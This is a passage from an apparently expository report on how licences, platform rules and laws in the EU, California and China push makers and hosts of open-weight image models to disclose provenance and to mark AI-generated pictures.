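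Violations are also harder to detect in open-weight models than in open-source software. A programmer can recognize a copied function in source code. Comparing two sets of weights may expose an ordinary fine-tune, but a distilled model may share no weights with its parent, and weights files don't list the training data. Even when a violation is obvious, someone has to pursue it. A large laboratory has lawyers but little reason to pursue hobbyists, and open-weight models have no well-known equivalent of the Free Software Foundation, which defends the GPL.

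Many companies would escape such a duty anyway. The greeting-card company, for example, runs Inkwell on its own server and sends customers only pictures. It never distributes the model, so a condition like the GPL's would not apply. Under some software licences, the duty is also owed to people who use a modified program over a network, and a model licence could include the same term.

According to Choksi and colleagues, Meta's licence requires anyone who fine-tunes Llama 3 to include "Llama 3" in the new model's name. The name is easy to check, and readers can use it to find the original model card. But the rule doesn't require makers to describe what they changed, and Meta would still have to find the models whose makers left the name out.

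Trademarks can also encourage disclosure. The Debian project let companies call their discs "official" only if they made them from Debian's master copy and included the source code. The laboratory behind Kestrel could allow an "official Kestrel derivative" badge only on models that keep its card and list their changes. This would not depend on copyright in the weights. Makers who didn't want the badge could still disclose nothing, but users could easily find models that included this information.

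### Small groups with wide influence

A disclosure norm could reach most users even if only a small group of developers followed it. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that less than 1% of models on Hugging Face receive most of the downloads and likes. A small core of prolific developers also does much of the collaborating, often with one another. People in such a group have reputations to protect and are more likely to notice each other's omissions.

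Reputation alone may not be enough. Schweik and English found that developers were much less interested in showing off their skill than in getting software they needed. They also found that developers who gave more reasons for contributing were more likely to have successful projects. If disclosure works similarly, a model card that helps its maker remember the settings, attracts users and earns credit should last longer than one that does only one of these.

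Large publishers can also set an example, since copying a good model card is easier than inventing one. BLOOM, for example, was released with open weights, a responsible-use licence and a published estimate of its carbon emissions. But people also copy what large publishers leave out. Garrido-Merchán points out that in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI developers, companies did worst on the data, labour and computing behind their models. Hobbyists who follow their example would explain how to run a model but not what went into making it.

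## Platform rules and laws that back disclosure

Well-known publishers can only set an example, but a hosting platform can refuse an upload and a government can fine the company behind an app. Platforms and governments have begun to use these powers, mostly to make people mark AI-generated content and much less to make them explain where a model came from.

### What changes when a norm gains a gatekeeper

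A gatekeeper controls something uploaders want, such as space on a popular site. If a site rejects every model without a card, uploaders will write one regardless of what they think others do. The norm is then less likely to collapse as it does in the threshold models, because one uploader's lapse no longer gives the next a reason to stop disclosing.

However, gatekeepers can enforce only what they can check. An automated check can detect an empty field but not a false entry. An uploader who won't spend 40 minutes on a full card may spend two minutes on one that passes the check, much as some Civitai members satisfy the site's metadata rule with placeholder settings. The simulated licence policies for Hugging Face have the same limitation.

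The companies that model platforms depend on may not prioritize disclosure. Payment companies, for example, pushed Civitai to ban deepfake adapters and some sexual content, but there is no sign that they asked about training data.

### What Hugging Face requires and what it encourages

Hugging Face could require disclosure but rarely does. Its documentation encourages uploaders to write a model card and list the licence, training datasets and base model, but the site accepts models without any of these. Its rules on content are stricter. For example, uploads that represent real people require those people's consent.

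Publishers can be stricter about their own models by gating them, which requires visitors to share their contact details or accept terms before downloading. Meta does this for Llama. People can still avoid gating by finding a re-uploaded copy.

Hugging Face could require a base-model field with little downside, especially if the answers included "trained from scratch" and "I don't know". It might lose some uploads from people whose scripts fill in few fields. But even a rule that covered only first-generation derivatives would help many users.

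### How signed provenance data works

The new marking rules rely heavily on signed provenance data, which addresses a major weakness of generation settings: anyone can forge them. The leading standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. A program that supports the standard does three things when it makes a picture:

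1. It computes a hash of the picture, which changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and some statements, for instance that an AI system made the picture.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.

Other software can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has edited the statements or the picture. The signature doesn't prove that the statements were true, and anyone can delete the whole record.

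Ordinary edits also break the link between record and picture. WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that works on video and audio evidence, explains that the link is designed to break when someone crops a file or converts it to another format. The editing program can write a new record that links back to the old one, but many don't. In the group's review of credentials on major platforms, breaks with no replacement record were among the most common causes of lost provenance data.

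Signatures on images from open models are also harder to trust. A company that generates images on its own server can keep the private key there, but someone who runs a model at home needs a key on her own computer, and anyone who extracts that key can sign false statements. A hobbyist could still sign with a personal key, but viewers would have little reason to trust a name they didn't recognize.

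### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as AI-made. A provider is someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The duty covers pictures, video, audio and text, as far as marking is technically feasible.

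The EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Free and open-source systems get no exemption from this duty, although the Act exempts them from much else. But according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people who release an open-source component, such as a model, have no marking duty unless the component is itself an AI system. The Commission only encourages them to build marking into their models. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

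In the greeting-card example, the duty therefore probably begins with the app. The linocut adapter and the merged model, Inkwell, are components. Kestrel, the original model, is also a component if the laboratory publishes only the weights, but the laboratory may have released a system if it also supplies a ready-to-use program. The greeting-card company offers a system under its own name, so it has to mark every picture, even though it never received Kestrel's watermark.

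The company's customers don't have to label their cards, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission gives a similar example: if someone makes deepfakes for a personal Christmas card, the provider of the system must still mark them, but the sender doesn't have to label them.

Only professional users must add visible labels, and only to deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. A linocut birthday card from the app needs just the machine-readable mark, which most recipients will never check.

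The duty falls on the makers of apps and sites built on other companies' models, who did least in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues. It may also apply to Hugging Face, which could count as the provider of the unmarked widgets in that study. Sites that only pass on other people's AI content have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve existing marks.

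### How the Code of Practice changed

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code for companies that want to show they comply with Article 50. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft, from December 2025, called for open-weight models to have marks encoded in their weights during training, so that companies building on these models could comply more easily.

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) came out in June 2026. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" for purely voluntary ones. Model developers are only encouraged to add watermarks at the model level. The law firm Freshfields also describes the model-level requirements as softer than before.

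This was a setback for anyone who hoped marks would survive in derivative models. But the experts may have had little choice. The Act puts the duty on providers of systems, and a code about complying with the Act can't easily bind people who have no duty under it.

Signatories must generally mark pictures, video and audio with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also provide a way to detect the marks, usually free of charge. Bontcheva and colleagues waive the requirement to keep keys secret where that isn't possible, for example when a system runs on a home computer. The exception makes compliance possible, but a signature from a key that anyone can copy is weak evidence of who made a picture.

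Signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata marks. For open-source systems and models, they can instead note in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is best practice. A signatory that offers an open-source image generator must still mark the generated images.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed at least one section of the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The section on marking had 103 signatories, including Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. Hugging Face, Civitai, Stability AI and Alibaba weren't on the list. Companies that didn't sign have the same legal duties as those that did, and may comply with the Act in other ways.

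Black Forest Labs may be the most important signatory for open image models, because so many apps run on its models. If it also followed the voluntary advice to build marks into its weights, many small app makers could meet part of their duty without doing anything.

### Less paperwork in return for openness

The AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act waives both requirements for models under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The waiver doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". EU Reporter (2025) described Commission guidelines that clarified these transparency conditions.

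This trade is reasonable where published files can replace a report. Engineers can work out a model's layout from its files, but not what data it was trained on. Developers of open models therefore still have to publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The summary addresses one of the largest gaps in voluntary disclosure.

The requirement will rarely apply to hobbyists. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is substantial. As a rule of thumb, that means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a linocut adapter takes a tiny fraction of that.

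### California's three laws

California started with a narrow law and widened it twice. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) covered only producers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They had to put a latent disclosure, meaning hidden information about the content's origin, into pictures, video and audio, but not text. They also had to offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label.

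The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 and extended it to other companies. From 1 January 2027, social networks and similar platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must check for provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. A separate duty for sites that host models starts the same day, and one for camera makers starts in 2028.

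The law's duties for social networks apply only to data that follows a standard from an established standards body. Content Credentials, a newer form of disclosure, should qualify, but the plain text that hobbyists' image tools save with a picture probably doesn't. A social network could therefore preserve a picture's signed credentials but continue to discard its prompt and seed.

The third law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. Many commentaries describe earlier drafts, which differ in important ways from the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026). The law removes the million-user threshold, so a covered provider is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

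A covered provider must include a latent disclosure "to the extent it is technically feasible". The disclosure must provide, directly or through a link to a permanent website, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The provider must still offer a free tool for checking the disclosure, but can now direct users to another party's tool.

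SB 1000 also drops the requirement to offer a visible label. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the bill's author worries that such labels imply unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to tell where content came from. Both points seem right, but removing the option leaves ordinary viewers to depend on platforms and checking tools.

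### The dispute over revoking licences

In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and Mozilla in objecting to part of the draft of SB 1000. The draft required providers to include licence terms requiring the system to stay in compliance with the law and allowing the provider to end the licence of anyone who modified it so that it no longer complied. It also required a provider who knew that an identifiable licensee had done this to end the licence within 72 hours.

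The coalition argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so programmers can safely build on each other's work. It also thought the requirement was unnecessary because the law already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It proposed following the EU's Code of Practice and accepting a notice in the documentation.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, rejected the objection. Its reply came from Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, and made three main arguments:

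- The widely used generative AI systems aren't free software anyway.
- Permissive licences such as MIT allow people to add terms when they redistribute the software.
- The GPL already ends the rights of anyone who violates it, and it tells people who can't satisfy both the GPL and another legal obligation to stop distributing the software.

The first argument fits a chatbot on a company's server better than it fits an open-weight image model. Someone who downloads weights under a permissive licence already has permission to use, change and share them, even if the developer kept the training data secret. The second argument is correct, but a licence with an added marking condition would no longer offer the freedom people expect from the MIT label. The third shows that the GPL already covers such conflicts, but it does so by requiring distribution to stop, which is what the coalition feared.

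WITNESS sided with the Conservancy. It argued that once a licensee has removed the disclosures, the provider's own compliance protects nobody and only the threat of termination would work. If some AI content carries marks and similar content doesn't, people may learn to ignore the marks.

An August post on the software blog The Build took a position between the two. It argued that the clause would hardly affect people who publish weights under permissive licences, because the draft didn't make them monitor anyone. But it criticized the draft for assuming that one provider's decision could stop everyone further down the chain from sharing a model.

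The coalition got most of what it wanted. The enacted law requires providers to notify licensees of their legal obligations, but not to add special terms to the licence. Providers can now either end the licence or follow what Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes as a process of notice, remediation and reporting.

If Kestrel's laboratory learns that a named company has modified Kestrel so that it no longer adds the disclosure, the laboratory has 72 hours to end the company's licence or send it a notice. A company that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to tell the laboratory which it did. If the company does not reply, or says it did neither, the laboratory must report it to the state's Attorney General.

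This is still stricter than the EU's documentation note because the licensee has to act. But the law now imposes that duty, so the laboratory can leave an irrevocable licence in place. The laboratory doesn't have to look for violations, and it can't notify an anonymous uploader. The process will therefore work best against identifiable companies and hardly at all against someone who uploads a merge from a throwaway account.

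WITNESS also suggested that AI systems that crop or resize a picture should write an updated disclosure linked to the original, but the Legislature did not adopt this. Under the law, such minor changes don't require a new disclosure, even when they break the old one.

### A hobbyist's fine-tune

Suppose a student in Ohio fine-tunes Kestrel on watercolours and uploads the complete model to Hugging Face, where Californians can download it. She now seems to be a covered provider, even if only twelve people use her model. She needs to include a latent disclosure where feasible, point users to a checking tool, and tell licensees about their obligations.

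The notice and the link are easy, but the disclosure is much harder, because other people will make the pictures on their own computers. If Kestrel's decoder had a watermark trained into it, the mark might survive her fine-tuning, but it would identify Kestrel's laboratory instead of her. She could try to train in a new mark that linked to her own page, but it would be the same in every picture, so it couldn't record when someone made each one. A program that runs the model could add the date, but she doesn't control which program people use.

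The Build argues that because people who have the weights can always remove a mark, either the words "technically feasible" excuse open models from the requirement or publishing them in California is illegal. The first reading seems much more plausible, since the Legislature wrote rules for sites that offer weights for download, which would make little sense if it had meant to ban such downloads. But "feasible" could still require some steps, such as keeping a parent model's watermark or recommending a program that adds one. Until a court or the Attorney General explains the phrase, a cautious student can't be sure what is enough to comply.

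The possible penalties are out of proportion to her project. Each day of a violation carries a separate $5,000 penalty, so a month could cost $150,000. Only the Attorney General and city or county lawyers can sue, and a student's watercolour project is unlikely to be among their first cases.

An adapter would be a harder case. Because it can't generate anything without its base model, its maker could argue that it isn't a generative AI system. This matters on Civitai, where adapters and other add-ons far outnumber complete models.

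The table compares the apparent duties in the greeting-card example.

| Who | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that publishes Kestrel's weights | No marking duty for a bare model | Latent disclosure where feasible |
| Maker of the linocut adapter | No marking duty for a component | Unclear |
| Maker of Inkwell | No marking duty for a bare model | Latent disclosure where feasible |
| Greeting-card company | Must mark every picture where feasible | Latent disclosure where feasible |
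| Site hosting the weights | No marking duty for hosting alone | From 2027, must not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required disclosures |

Before SB 1000 became law, the leaders of the EU code's working group on marking called the European and Californian rules aligned, in a statement from the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The two sets of rules call for similar marks, but California now requires far more of people who publish models without running a service.

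### What model hosts must do from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't add the disclosures California requires. This rule originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 kept the rule's wording but widened its scope, so it can now cover image, video and audio models from anyone, and small hosts are not exempt.

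The law's effect depends largely on the word "knowingly". Hugging Face can't test every model by hand, and a weights file alone often won't show whether the model's images will carry a disclosure. The law may also discourage hosts from investigating, because they must act on the violations they find.

It may also discourage honest model cards, much as a ban can discourage honest tags on deepfake adapters. If an uploader writes "I removed the watermark" and the host's staff read the card, the host can no longer easily claim ignorance, as it could if the uploader had said nothing.

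The Build predicts that hosts will respond with filters, a block on visitors from California, or a form in which uploaders attest that their models comply. A form seems the most likely for a large site, because it is cheap and doesn't turn away users, but many uploaders would attest without ever having tested for a watermark. Smaller hosts might well block visitors. Civitai blocked those from the United Kingdom in July 2025 because of that country's online safety law.

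The fines that model hosts face are less clear than the commentary suggests. California law counts each day of a violation as a new violation for covered providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but it doesn't list model hosts. A host therefore seems to face $5,000 per violation, without the daily multiplier, though a court could treat each model as a separate violation.

### China's labelling rules

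China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the European and Californian duties. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must add visible labels to many kinds of realistic content and record its origin in the file's metadata. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

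Unlike the EU's Article 50, the Chinese rules give a large role to the platforms that spread content. Platforms must check uploaded files for metadata, and if they find none but detect signs of AI, they must tell viewers that the content may be AI-generated. The system therefore depends less on the person who ran the model. It could catch some unmarked pictures from open models, but it could also flag real photographs as possibly AI-generated.

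These duties mostly apply to services and content, so a Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights may have no more obligations than a European one. Alibaba has to label images from its own apps in China, but a foreign hobbyist who downloads Qwen-Image doesn't automatically get the labelling software.

### Whether duties strengthen or replace the norm

Most promisingly, the EU's duty gives app companies a reason to care whether a base model comes with a watermark and usable provenance data, which they used to ignore. The greeting-card company now needs both and would save work by choosing a model that includes them, so a laboratory that supplies them would gain customers. This restores part of the unravelling argument, at least for facts that help a buyer comply with the law.

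The benefit doesn't extend to most of what model cards are supposed to contain. California requires disclosure of the name of the system that made a picture but not the model behind it, and the EU's code makes naming the model optional. The greeting-card company could comply with both without mentioning Inkwell. None of the marking rules would have required Cursor to reveal that it had built on Kimi. These rules also don't require the adapter's maker to say whose linocuts he scanned.

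Legal duties could even weaken the norms around these other facts if uploaders come to think the legal minimum is all anyone can expect of them. It is too early to know, but researchers could compare how often uploaders name base models and training data before and after January 2027. California's marking duty covers neither disclosure, so any change would be better evidence about the norm than a count of watermarks.

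There is better evidence that strict rules can lead users to move models to other hosts. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that after Civitai banned adapters that depict real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. But those users were avoiding a ban on the models themselves. A rule that only requires a mark gives people less reason to leave, especially if leaving would mean losing their audience, credit and, on Civitai, tips.

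Uploaders whose users want realistic pictures that nobody can identify as AI-made have the most reason to leave the large sites. If they leave, disclosure rates on those sites will rise, even if just as many unmarked models remain in circulation. Anyone who measures disclosure only on Hugging Face and Civitai would then mistake these uploaders' departure for an improvement.
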